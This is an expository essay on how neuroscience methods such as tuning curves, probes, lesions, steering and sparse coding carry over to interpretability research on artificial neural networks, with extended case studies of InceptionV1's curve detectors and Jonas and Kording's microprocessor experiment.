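A tuning curve shows how a cell's response changes as an experimenter varies one property of the stimulus, such as the angle of Hubel and Wiesel's slits of light. The same experiment is much easier on a unit in an artificial network, because an ordinary network gives the same response to an image each time and researchers can test it with an almost unlimited number of images. Entezari and Bair (2019) describe how severely the number of images is limited in animals. Some cells in V4 seem to respond best to moderately blurred edges, but the evidence comes from simple shapes. Testing those cells with a broad range of natural images is nearly impossible, because researchers can show an awake monkey only so many pictures while recording from one cell.

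Feature visualisation doesn't require the researcher to choose the stimuli. It starts with an arbitrary image x and repeatedly changes the pixels in whichever direction increases the unit's activity a:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

where η sets the size of each step. For the edge unit from the first section, with weights of −1, 0 and 1, the derivatives are the weights themselves. Starting from three grey pixels (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and moving in steps of 0.1, the image becomes (0, 0.5, 1) after five steps. The left pixel is black, the right one is white, and the middle one is still grey because it has no effect on the unit.

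The method can mislead when a unit responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic and give the example of one in an image network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A search for only the best image might find a cat's whiskers and miss the cars. To guard against this, researchers also look at photographs that activate the unit to different degrees. For example, in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) divided the range from zero to a unit's maximum activation into ten equal intervals and sampled photographs at random from each.

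Even a correct description of what activates a unit doesn't establish its role in the network's decisions. Kästner and Crook cite Freiesleben's conclusion that feature visualisation alone can't support claims about that role. They also describe a case where it helped explain a network's mistake. CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, could mislabel an apple if somebody attached a piece of paper with another word written on it. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, researchers used feature visualisation and example images to find units that respond to the same thing in several forms. One responded to photographs and sketches of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". Because such units respond to both pictures and words, the mistake is much less surprising.

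Shah cautions that CLIP's mistaken answer, "iPod", does not show that the network failed to register the apple, because the researchers had asked it to complete a caption with a single label.

### Decoding and linear probes

Neuroscientists use multivariate pattern analysis to test whether a brain area contains information that no single cell or voxel carries reliably. They train a simple classifier on the pattern of activity across many voxels and test it on new recordings. If the classifier can distinguish faces from houses, the area's activity must differ between the two.

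A linear probe does this for a network layer. Given the layer's activity a, it estimates the probability that the input has some property, such as containing a face:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Training the probe changes only w and b, not the network. Kästner and Crook report that probing was derived from multivariate pattern analysis, which makes it one of the clearest cases of a method moving from neuroscience to AI. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, point out that probing existed long before mechanistic interpretability, whose researchers later adopted it. Language researchers had criticised those in the newer field for rediscovering methods that language researchers already used.

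Probes are useful when a network can do something but has no obvious unit for it. Shah reports that CLIP could often identify whether a photograph came from San Francisco, although researchers found no San Francisco unit. The information might be spread over many units, and a probe can combine their activity.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Suppose one unit in a layer tracks the watermark from the earlier example, but the next layer gives that unit a weight of 0. A probe can detect the watermark perfectly, even though the unit has no effect on the network's answer. Decoding from brains has the same weakness, since a classifier can detect a difference that later brain areas may not use.

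One remedy is to remove the information and see what changes. If v is the direction the probe reads, scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces a with

a′ = a − (a·v)v

In the example, v is (0, 1), so the state (1, 1) becomes (1, 0). The probe can no longer detect the watermark, but the network's answer stays the same, which shows that the answer did not depend on the watermark. Changing the state makes the method an intervention rather than an observation. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka use this distinction to classify the whole field.

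### Lesions and ablation

Much early knowledge of what brain areas do came from studying people with brain damage. If a patient can see objects but not recognise faces, this suggests that the damaged area is needed to recognise faces. In animals, researchers can cause the damage themselves or silence an area temporarily.

Ablation is the equivalent of a brain lesion in an artificial network. The researcher sets a unit's activity to zero, or to its average, and measures how the network's answers change. Ablation is exact and reversible, and the rest of the network does not reorganise itself afterwards as an injured brain might.

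Setting a unit's activity to zero can have a different effect from replacing it with its average. Suppose a unit has an activity of 5 for every image, and the next layer subtracts 5 to compensate. The unit carries no information, so removing it should not change the network's answers. Replacing its activity with the average leaves them unchanged, but setting it to zero shifts every score by 5 and could ruin them.

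In 2018, Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind removed units from image networks and found that a unit's selectivity for a category was a poor guide to how much its removal reduced accuracy. But a study by Zhou and colleagues in the same year found that removing a selective unit could cause many errors in a particular category while barely changing average accuracy. Averaging accuracy over a thousand categories can hide damage to one of them, just as a general intelligence test might miss a patient's trouble recognising faces.

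Redundancy can also hide a unit's role. If two units both detect horses, and the network answers "horse" when either is active, removing just one has no effect. A researcher who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Removing both would show that the network depends on them, but a layer of 500 units has 124,750 pairs and far more groups of three or more, so nobody can test every combination.

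### Electrical stimulation and activation steering

A lesion shows whether a system needs some activity, while stimulation tests whether adding activity is enough to change behaviour. In a classic experiment, monkeys judged which way dots on a screen were moving while researchers passed a small current through a cluster of cells that responded to one direction. The monkeys then chose that direction more often.

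To steer a network, a researcher adds a direction v to a layer's activity while the network is running:

a′ = a + αv

A common way to find v is to subtract the average activity for one kind of input from the average for another. Suppose two units have average activities of 4 and 1 for horses and 1 and 3 for dogs. Then v is (3, −2), and adding it to the dog average gives the horse average. Rabiza mentions that activating particular features in a language model predictably changes what it writes.

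If the strength α is too large, the network can end up in a state that no image could produce. With α at 10, the same dog average becomes (31, −17), and units with a cut-off at zero cannot output −17. The network's response to such a state may reveal little about how the network normally works. Grujičić and Illari raised the same objection to driving V4 neurons above their natural range.

Steering can also succeed without being the best way to control a network or the best evidence of how it works. In AxBench, a 2025 comparison of ways to control language models, Wu and colleagues found that putting an instruction in the prompt worked better than any steering method they tested. This result is a criticism of steering as a way to control models. It doesn't refute a causal claim based on a successful intervention, but it is a reason to ask for more than a few striking examples.

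### Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding began as a theory of why simple cells respond as they do. Olshausen and Field proposed in 1996 that the visual cortex describes each scene with only a few active cells out of many. They tested the idea by training a program on small patches of natural photographs. The program represented a patch I as a weighted sum of learned patterns φᵢ, and minimised

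E = ‖I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the patch. The second penalises active patterns, for example with S(aᵢ) = |aᵢ|. A larger λ makes the program use fewer patterns. The patterns it learned were small, oriented light and dark bands, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. This is good evidence that sparseness could explain those receptive fields, though other principles can produce similar ones.

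A sparse autoencoder applies the idea to the activity x of a network layer instead of an image. It is a small extra network that calculates a set of feature activities fᵢ and rebuilds x from them:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction in the layer's activity, and eᵢ, cᵢ, dᵢ and b all come from training. Olshausen and Field's program had to search for the best coefficients for every new patch, while an autoencoder calculates them in a single step. In the version Gorton used, the quantity to minimise is

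loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise reduce it by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to compensate, without making the description any sparser.

The method can separate features that share units. Suppose a layer with two units represents three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activity (0.6, 0.8) could come from the third feature alone, or from the first two together at strengths of 0.6 and 0.8. Both descriptions reproduce the activity exactly, but the first has a penalty of λ and the second a penalty of 1.4λ, so training favours the first. That choice is correct only if features are sparse. If the first two features often appeared together in those proportions, the autoencoder could wrongly represent the combination as a separate feature.

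In the study Rabiza describes, researchers at Anthropic trained such autoencoders on 8 billion samples of activity from a small language model. They decomposed a layer of 512 units into over 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater found the features much easier to interpret than the units, without knowing which were which.

A feature can be easy to interpret without being one of the network's real parts. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from the same language model, changing only the random starting weights, and in one large case only about 30% of the features recurred. One would expect more of them to recur if they were the model's natural parts. In the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests in new kinds of data better than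 probes built on autoencoder features, and they decided to give autoencoders less priority.

These results are evidence against treating an autoencoder's output as a complete list of parts, but a particular feature can still be real if interventions confirm what it does. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) review methods ranging from studying single units to tracing circuits, and conclude that explainable AI is still far from explaining everything language models do.

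### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The most thorough study of a vision network with these methods examined ten units in InceptionV1, a 2014 convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Each unit responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at a particular orientation. The units developed this response even though the network was trained only to label photographs.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose to study curves because researchers disagreed about whether networks contain meaningful features at all. Most accepted that early layers detect edges, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. Curves are also easy to draw, and the units that detect them are in the last of five early layers, so the team could trace every connection back to the pixels.

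The first method was feature visualisation, which searches for an image that strongly activates a unit. The search always produced a curve, even with an extra term that rewarded different kinds of image. Since everything in the final image is there because it increased the unit's activity, this is evidence that curves cause the activity.

The next test used natural images. Unit 379 was active in only 11% of cases. It responded most strongly to clear curves at the right orientation, and weakly to curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Curves turned by more than 45 degrees inhibited it most. But many of its strongest responses were to pictures of clocks, so it could have been a clock detector.

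To find out which part of a picture mattered, Cammarata and colleagues calculated attributions for the units in the previous layer instead of the pixels. Before the cut-off at zero, each earlier unit's contribution is its activity multiplied by the connecting weight. They turned these contributions into an image, which showed the curved edge of the clock.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 pictures by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong orientation and unrelated images, without seeing how active the unit had been. The labels matched its activity well, but strong responses were very rare. When the unit was active, it was usually only weakly active, often for pictures he had labelled as unrelated.

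Whether this matters depends on how one weighs weak responses. *Curve Detectors* multiplies each level of activity by how often it occurs. For example, an activity of 1 that occurs in 10% of cases contributes 0.1 to the average, while an activity of 20 that occurs in 1% of cases contributes 0.2. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output. Cammarata and colleagues think much of the rest came from faint curves that the labelling missed, because attribution revealed curves in many of those pictures. This is plausible but slightly circular, since it uses the network's own features to decide whether a picture contains a curve. The 55% figure therefore doesn't rule out a second, weaker function.

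The next two tests came from visual neuroscience. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one unit, its activity gradually fell and that of the unit for the next orientation rose. They also drew artificial curves, as physiologists had done to study curve-detecting cells, and varied the radius and orientation. Some simple drawings produced activity 24 standard deviations above the unit's average on photographs. Changes of colour or brightness made little difference. Sharp angles produced weaker responses, but rounding the corner strengthened them.

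In the same drawings, barely visible changes to a curve sometimes shifted a unit's activity by several standard deviations. A unit that detects curves across a wide range of images can therefore still be easy to disturb.

The work so far is localisation, because it assigns one job, detecting a curve at a certain orientation, to one unit. It doesn't explain how the unit does that job. To explain this, the researchers decomposed the job into smaller ones by tracing the connections backwards. They used feature visualisation to label the units in all five layers and grouped them into families, such as detectors for lines or colour contrasts. They then looked at the weights between families. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector to a later one. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the strong positive weights in the grid form a curve. The later unit is therefore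 most active when the earlier one detects a piece of curve at each point along the arc.

Following the connections all the way back gave a sequence of four stages:

1. Edge detectors respond to small boundaries at different angles.
2. Units that combine these edges respond to rudimentary lines.
3. Those units feed detectors for longer lines and for early, cruder curves.
4. The lines and early curves combine into the final curve detectors.

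Each stage is a sub-task, which the researchers again localised by assigning it to a particular family of units. In practice, they alternated between decomposition and localisation rather than doing all the decomposition first.

The circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, but the ten curve detectors are rotated copies of nearly the same design, as are many of the units that feed them. Someone who understands one copy mostly understands the others. Shah estimates that this repetition reduces the amount there is to understand by a factor of about 50.

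*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes the last step, recomposition, in which one of the researchers set the weights of an empty network by hand, following the four stages without consulting the original weights. The artificial units responded to drawn curves of various radii and orientations approximately as the natural ones did. Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, meaning that a wrong account of the circuit would probably have failed it.

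This is a strict test of whether the account explains the geometry of curves, but Shah notes that the handmade version did not handle different colours and textures as the original does. By the usual standard for recomposition, the account must be missing some parts, presumably those that make the units work on real photographs. The researchers had already identified the four stages from the weights, so the account does not rest only on matching responses, which would be weak evidence on their own.

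Olah and colleagues list seven arguments that the units detect curves, and identify three of them as classic methods of visual neuroscience: natural images, synthetic images and tuning curves. Three others are based on the circuit, namely how earlier units build the detectors, how later units use them to detect circles and spirals, and whether a handmade copy works. Neuroscience provided good ways to describe the units, but the best evidence for how they work came from reading and setting the network's weights, which no physiologist can do across a whole cortical circuit.

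Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the ten units but spent months. They argue that a quick look is usually enough to learn a unit's main function, and that they had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance. That may be true of curves, which people can recognise and name, but a quick look would be a poor guide to features nobody would think to look for. Shah also points out that 50,000 parameters is far fewer than the billions in a large language model.

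The list of ten was also incomplete. The orientations of the units left gaps, which Cammarata and colleagues explained partly by "double curve" units that respond to curves at two orientations. Gorton studied the five layers again by training sparse autoencoders on 5 billion samples of activity, with two to eight times as many features as the layers had units. Some of the features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others filled several of the gaps. The network had detectors for those orientations, but they were spread over several units, so studying one unit at a time could not find them.

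A double curve unit consisted mainly of three features, two for single curves and one that still responded to both. When Gorton increased λ, the double feature became weaker and the single ones stronger. This suggests that the double feature was an artifact of the method, but it also shows how much the features an autoencoder finds can depend on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presented the results as early examples and did not measure how many of the features were interpretable.

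### What has returned to neuroscience

Some physiologists now use networks as substitutes for animals. Entezari and Bair studied blur in a network because it had single units tuned similarly to V4 cells, and they could test those units with as many natural images as they liked. The result is a prediction about V4 that physiologists still have to test in a monkey, using a small number of well-chosen images.

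The value of such a prediction depends on why the unit resembles the cell. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* studies the units of an image classifier as a physiologist would study cells. The paper's reviewers objected that one shared property, a response that stays the same when a shape moves, was unsurprising because convolutional networks have it by design. The rotated copies among InceptionV1's curve detectors are more informative because they arose from training and were not built into the network's design. Together they cover the different orientations, somewhat like the cells Hubel and Wiesel found in the cortex.

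Another possible parallel is combing, in which curve detectors respond slightly more if short lines stick out from the curve. Cammarata and colleagues mention that another group used a process like feature visualisation on a cell in macaque V4 and found that a circular shape with lines sticking outwards was among the images that activated it most. They call this weak evidence, which seems right because it comes from a single cell.

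Neuroscientists knew of cells that respond to curvature before anyone looked for them in artificial networks. In *Curvature Sensitive Cells in the Modular Structure of the Visual Cortex*, Citti and Liontou (2026) model such cells in V1 mathematically. Their model is hierarchical and uses edge-detecting filters, like InceptionV1's circuit, but it also includes horizontal connections, which link cells within the same area. InceptionV1 passes information only forwards. If the model is right, the brain and the network share a feature but compute it differently, so they would meet the second degree of equivalence but not the third.

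The high-low frequency detector is the best candidate for a feature found in an artificial network before it was found in the brain. Olah and colleagues unexpectedly found units that respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and coarse detail on the other. These units can help detect the edge of an object against a blurred background. In 2023, Ding and colleagues reported something similar in the primary visual cortex of mice. They trained a network to predict the responses of individual cells, used it to generate varied images that should excite each cell, and confirmed the predictions in living mice. For many cells, one part of the receptive field responded to a fixed pattern and the other to a texture whose exact position did not matter. In the photographs that excited these cells most, the division between the two parts tended to fall on the edge of an object, with fine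 detail on one side and coarse detail on the other.

Ding and colleagues found this through a general search for what excites each cell, not by testing a prediction from InceptionV1. The match is also loose, because they defined the two parts by how much the pattern could vary, not by how fine it was. But they generated images with what is essentially feature visualisation with a reward for variety, applied to a model of a mouse's brain.

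## Whether the methods need a brain-like system

Reading and setting the weights of the curve circuit didn't require the network to resemble a brain. Rabiza's argument relies on that resemblance, but there are two other reasons to use mechanistic methods on AI.

Two properties make a system suitable for study with neuroscience methods. One is organised complexity, which means that the system has too many interacting parts for anyone to predict its behaviour from a list of them, but is orderly enough for groups of parts to have separate functions. The other is access, which neural networks offer because researchers can read every weight, repeat an experiment exactly and change one part while leaving the rest alone.

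| System | Resembles a brain | Organised complexity | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey visual cortex | It is part of one | Yes | No |
| Trained image network | In some respects | Yes, as far as researchers can tell | Yes |
| Simulated microprocessor | Very little | Yes | Yes |

The microprocessor is a good test of how much resemblance matters, because it has the other two properties almost without it.

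### Complexity and access in Kästner and Crook's argument

Kästner and Crook base their case mainly on complexity and access. They start from the premise that people do better to investigate a sufficiently complex AI system as they would an organism than as an ordinary piece of engineering, because its parts acquire their functions in training. This premise doesn't require the organism to be a brain, or the AI system to process images as a brain does.

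Kästner and Crook contrast their approach with a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which researchers pick a technique to answer one question in one setting. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to show which features mattered for a particular classification. This can help someone choose between two classifiers, but it doesn't show how either would behave on unfamiliar inputs. Kästner and Crook imagine an airport that scans for weapons with a system like CLIP, which a written label could fool. They argue that safety also requires an account of how the whole system is organised, because nobody can test every input in advance.

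Researchers studying AI borrow the life sciences' general approach to investigation more than any individual method. They look for patterns, propose functions, assign those functions to parts, combine evidence from several instruments and revise their explanation when it fails.

A strategy assumes less about the system being studied than a method does. Showing slits of light, as Hubel and Wiesel did, makes sense only for a system with a visual field, but dividing a job into smaller jobs and looking for the parts responsible also makes sense for an organ like the liver. One idea that helped Olah's team, the network motif (a small recurring pattern of connections), came from systems biology.

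The Transmitter's *Trading places* observes that machine-learning researchers often reinvent neuroscience's tools without meaning to borrow them. This is modest evidence that the tools suit a certain kind of problem and are not specific to brains. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had known nothing about neuroscience, but that is unlikely.

Trained networks are a promising target for methods from biology because they are complex and researchers can access their inner workings. Access alone wouldn't justify these methods, since nobody needs lesion studies to understand a ten-line program that anyone can read. The brain is also complex, but researchers have much less access to it, and progress has been slow.

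### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that large models have too many parameters to inspect one by one. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers look for patterns, each of which can involve many parameters and recur many times, like the rotated copies in the curve circuit. Software can do some of the searching, and a coarse description that leaves out individual parameters is enough to answer some questions. The reply depends on large models containing many such repeated patterns, and one circuit in an early vision network is limited evidence that they do.

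People may also lack the concepts to describe what a network does. Kästner and Crook grant that this would make the work harder, but inventing concepts is an ordinary part of science. Olah's group did so when it named high-low frequency detectors. Kästner and Crook see little reason to think that networks contain structure so alien that people could never grasp it. The metamers that look like noise are at least some reason to worry, because whatever they share with the original photographs has no obvious name.

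Another objection is that networks may not divide into parts with different functions. Kästner and Crook answer that the parts need not be the units or layers that engineers defined. They could be circuits, or patterns spread across many units. Systems decompose to different degrees, and only a serious attempt will show how well a particular network does. This is reasonable, but if researchers may draw the boundaries of a part anywhere, they can probably find parts in anything. Interventions limit this freedom, because changing a proposed part has to have the effect the researcher predicted.

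Companies might release models faster than anyone can explain them. Kästner and Crook hope that findings will transfer from one model to the next, partly because engineers are converging on similar architectures and partly because of the contravariance principle, the idea that hard tasks have few solutions. This argument depends on networks resembling one another, not on the resemblance to brains that Rabiza's argument requires. Kästner and Crook add that the slowness of explanation could be an advantage. If developers had to explain a system before using it where mistakes could do serious harm, political institutions would have time to respond. That is a reason to require explanations, but it doesn't make them easier to produce.

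They concede most to the objection that knowing a model's mechanism won't let researchers precisely predict its effects in society. They claim only that this knowledge will generalise to new situations better than separate techniques do.

The objection that bears most directly on the analogy is that neuroscientists don't understand the brain either. If decades of mechanistic research have left the brain largely unexplained, its record is a poor advertisement. Kästner and Crook answer with three advantages of access:

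- Developers know a network's architecture, learning algorithm, training goal, training data and weights.
- Researchers can carry out any experiment with complete precision and see all its effects inside the network.
- Engineers can design networks to be easier to study, for example by keeping operations linear where this costs little performance.

They conclude that these justify "cautious optimism". Outsiders often have much less access to commercial models, but a more basic weakness is that the argument depends on lack of access being a large part of what holds neuroscience back.

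### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested that assumption on a system that engineers understood completely. They chose the MOS 6502 processor, which was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the connections between its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording could therefore simulate it and record the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its "behaviours".

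They knew what a satisfying explanation would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. They wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead anyone towards this description.

The lesion study fixed one transistor at a time in the "on" state and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

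| Effect of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

A neuroscientist who found 186 transistors that were each necessary for only one game might conclude that each was specific to its game, and that some were Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two digits, that any game can use. Presumably, damaging a transistor stops just one game when only that game's opening instructions happen to depend on the transistor's operation. A different set of games would produce a different list of transistors that appear specific to one game.

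Other methods failed in similar ways. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted tuning curves. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but the five they show don't directly control that brightness. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game. An algorithm that sorts cells into types by their connections found several types of transistor, although the chip has only one physical type.

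They also tried Granger causality, which Sexton and Love used to look for signals from IT to V4. It correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's known influence on the registers.

Finally, they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but these matches revealed little about how the chip processes information.

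Jonas and Kording conclude that the methods revealed interesting structure but did not come close to recovering the hierarchy that engineering students learn. More data would not have helped because their data was already complete.

### Whether the chip or the methods were at fault

On one reading, the methods failed because they need a brain-like system. A typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and brains do far more in parallel. The chip sends most of its work through the same few circuits, so a lesion there stops everything. In a brain with separate areas for faces and movement, a lesion is more likely to impair one function and spare the other. Jonas and Kording themselves advise scepticism about generalising from processors to brains.

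The other reading is that the methods are weak on any target. Jonas and Kording favour this reading because many of the chip's differences from a brain should have made it easier to understand. The chip has one type of transistor, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. The chip is also small and deterministic, and its modules are more clearly separated. They see little reason to expect the same methods to give more meaningful results on brains.

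Testing the methods on trained networks is one way to compare the readings. These networks are more brain-like than the chip, so if the methods need a brain-like system, they should work better on the networks than on the chip.

Tuning curves do not clearly do better. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?* describes work in which Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist at New York University, and her colleagues found units in a neural network that responded only to certain objects. When they traced the flow of information, they found that those units had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to identify objects. The transistors tuned to brightness misled researchers in the same way.

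Lesioning, or disabling some of a network's units, has worked better. Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained a network of more than 100 million parameters to identify 450 types of object and 1,700 celebrities. Disabling some units impaired only face recognition, and disabling others impaired only object recognition, while damage to an early layer impaired both equally. When they trained a network to categorise food as well, they found units specialised for food, although they had expected none. Other groups have since reported areas of the human brain that specialise in food.

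The difference between this result and the Donkey Kong transistors may come more from the choice of tasks than from resemblance to the brain. Training had given faces and objects partly separate units, so comparing performance on the two tasks could reveal the division. The video games are all mixtures of the same basic operations. Jonas and Kording say their lesions would have been more informative if they could have controlled exactly which code was running, for example by making the chip repeat the same sum. That control would not have made the chip any more like a brain. Lesions would also be hard to interpret in a human brain if the task were playing Donkey Kong.

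The second reading therefore seems closer to the truth, but Jonas and Kording describe their own use of the methods as naive. They applied each method separately and did not use the results to form and test a hypothesis. Kästner and Crook's strategy consists largely of forming and testing hypotheses in this way, so the experiment doesn't refute it. The experiment does weaken their reply about access, because complete access produced very little understanding by itself. It also weakens premise 3 of the argument from brains to AI, because if a method can produce convincing but false findings on a chip, some of its apparent successes in neuroscience may be false too.

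The chip also shows that a system can have an excellent mechanistic explanation without being brain-like. Engineers can describe it part by part, from instructions down to transistors, because people designed it. Trained networks come with no such plan, so researchers who start from the finished system may not find an explanation even if one exists.

### Networks as a test of the methods

If neuroscience methods are in doubt, researchers could assess them by applying them to artificial networks. Lindsay and Bau (2023) propose this in *Testing methods of neural systems understanding*. They argue in the abstract, as reprinted by Northeastern University, that it would provide "a much-needed test" of what the methods can do.

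Lindsay (2022) had already developed the idea at length in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*. She considers networks a better testing ground than a microprocessor because their units add up weighted inputs and many of them work in parallel, as neurons do. But the networks only have to satisfy the assumptions built into the tool; they do not have to work the way brains do. She compares this with studying two species that perform the same task. A good method should reveal something about each animal, even if it shows that they solve the task differently.

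Whether a method suits a network depends on whether the network has the properties the method assumes. This requirement is more precise than resemblance to the brain, and it differs from one method to another. For example, a method that looks for linear relations between parts will miss nonlinear ones in a brain, a network or a chip. How well the network predicts activity in the inferior temporal cortex is mostly irrelevant to whether the method suits it.

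Lindsay disagrees with Jonas and Kording, who ran the microprocessor study, about what makes a good test. Jonas and Kording wanted a system whose workings they knew, so that they could recognise a wrong answer. Lindsay prefers trained networks because nobody knows the answer in advance. Researchers who know the answer may unknowingly steer a method towards it, and may design methods that find only the simple mechanisms they expected. She would judge a method by whether further experiments confirm predictions based on the account it suggests.

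Both kinds of test seem necessary. Jonas and Kording could dismiss the tuning to brightness so quickly only because they knew how the chip worked. But a method that succeeds only on textbook circuits could still fail on a mechanism nobody has imagined.

Another benefit of access, in Lindsay's scheme, is that it removes excuses. When researchers can't make sense of a brain recording, they can blame a chemical signal they didn't measure or an area they didn't record. With a network they have every number, so if they can't explain it, their methods or ideas must be at fault.

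Lindsay also takes seriously the possibility that nobody will find a simple account of either system. Some neuroscientists would prefer to describe a brain or network by its architecture, goal and learning rule, instead of describing step by step what it learned. Lindsay thinks a description shorter than a full list of weights and activities should exist, but she doesn't guarantee it. She says neuroscientists should take note if extensive tests on networks find none.

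### More than one explanation of the same network

Even a network small enough to write on one line can have two explanations. Suppose its job is to answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs, x and y, is on. It has four units:

a = max(0, x − y)

b = max(0, y − x)

c = max(0, x + y)

d = max(0, x + y − 1)

It answers "yes" if a + b + c − 2d is greater than ½.

| x | y | a | b | c | d | a + b + c − 2d |
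|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher removes c and d, the total is 0, 1, 1, 0 and every answer is still correct. The network then seems to check whether either input is on without the other. If the researcher removes a and b instead, the total is again 0, 1, 1, 0, but now the network seems to count the inputs and cancel the count when both are on. Both pairs reproduce the behaviour perfectly but suggest different algorithms.

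Removing one unit at a time would be even more misleading. The network still answers correctly without a, b or c, but without d it wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs are on. A lesion study would identify d as the only essential unit, even though a and b alone give the right answers when c and d are both removed.

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) tested whether mechanistic interpretability gives a unique explanation of a network's behaviour in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks small enough to list every candidate explanation and judged the candidates by the field's usual standards. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. When they instead started with candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, more than one algorithm fitted, and a single algorithm could fit in more than one place.

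Their result is partly a criticism of the standards. In the example, the full network uses all four units, so an account that leaves out two of them describes a different network that gives the same answers. A stricter standard, requiring the explanation to match the internal activity too, would rule out both short accounts but make explanations longer. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict and control a network may not need a unique explanation. Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to know whether a network and a brain use the same algorithm.

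Larger models have a similar problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Leask and colleagues (2025) as evidence that the features a sparse autoencoder finds are only one way to divide up a model's activity. Leask and colleagues found that a feature for Einstein in one autoencoder could break down into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Whether Einstein counts as one feature or three therefore depends on how finely the researcher divides the activity.

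An explanation can also vary in its details while staying the same at a higher level. Hu and colleagues report a 2026 result in which autoencoders trained from different starting points found different individual features but much the same subspaces. For example, one run might describe a flat surface with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another might describe the same surface with (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Hu and colleagues also cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, while the components that carried it out changed. Researchers might therefore agree on an explanation in terms of subspaces or algorithms, even if they can't agree on the individual features or components.

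### How hard circuits are to find

The network with four units has 16 possible subsets of units, few enough to check by hand, but a network with 50 units has about a quadrillion. Researchers who look for the smallest circuit behind a behaviour therefore use shortcuts, such as removing units one at a time. The example shows that this shortcut can mislead.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that, for many versions of the problem, no algorithm can avoid the enormous search in every case, under standard assumptions in computer science. Some versions stay hard even when the researcher looks only for a small circuit or accepts an approximate answer. The proofs concern simple layered networks.

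These results cover the worst case. A problem that is hard in general can still be easy for the examples people meet in practice, and training may produce unusually orderly networks. But a researcher can't assume that the next circuit will be as repetitive as the curve circuit, and full access to a network doesn't help if the search would take too long to complete.

Adolfi and colleagues also proved that some less ambitious searches are feasible. One is the search for a working circuit with at least one unit that it needs in order to work. A researcher can remove units in turn until the behaviour breaks, then put the last one back. The resulting circuit may still contain units that do nothing, so it is a poor candidate for a complete explanation, but the researcher has identified a unit that the behaviour depends on in that circuit.

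These limits affect Kästner and Crook's reply about size. Once found, recurring patterns reduce how much a researcher has to understand, and automation speeds up the search for them, but neither guarantees that the search will finish.

### Cautions from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have often mistaken an interesting finding for an explanation, and interpretability researchers can learn from those mistakes whether or not networks resemble brains. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that the two fields face the same problems because both try to explain how a complex system produces its behaviour. They say the main difference is that networks are far more accessible than brains.

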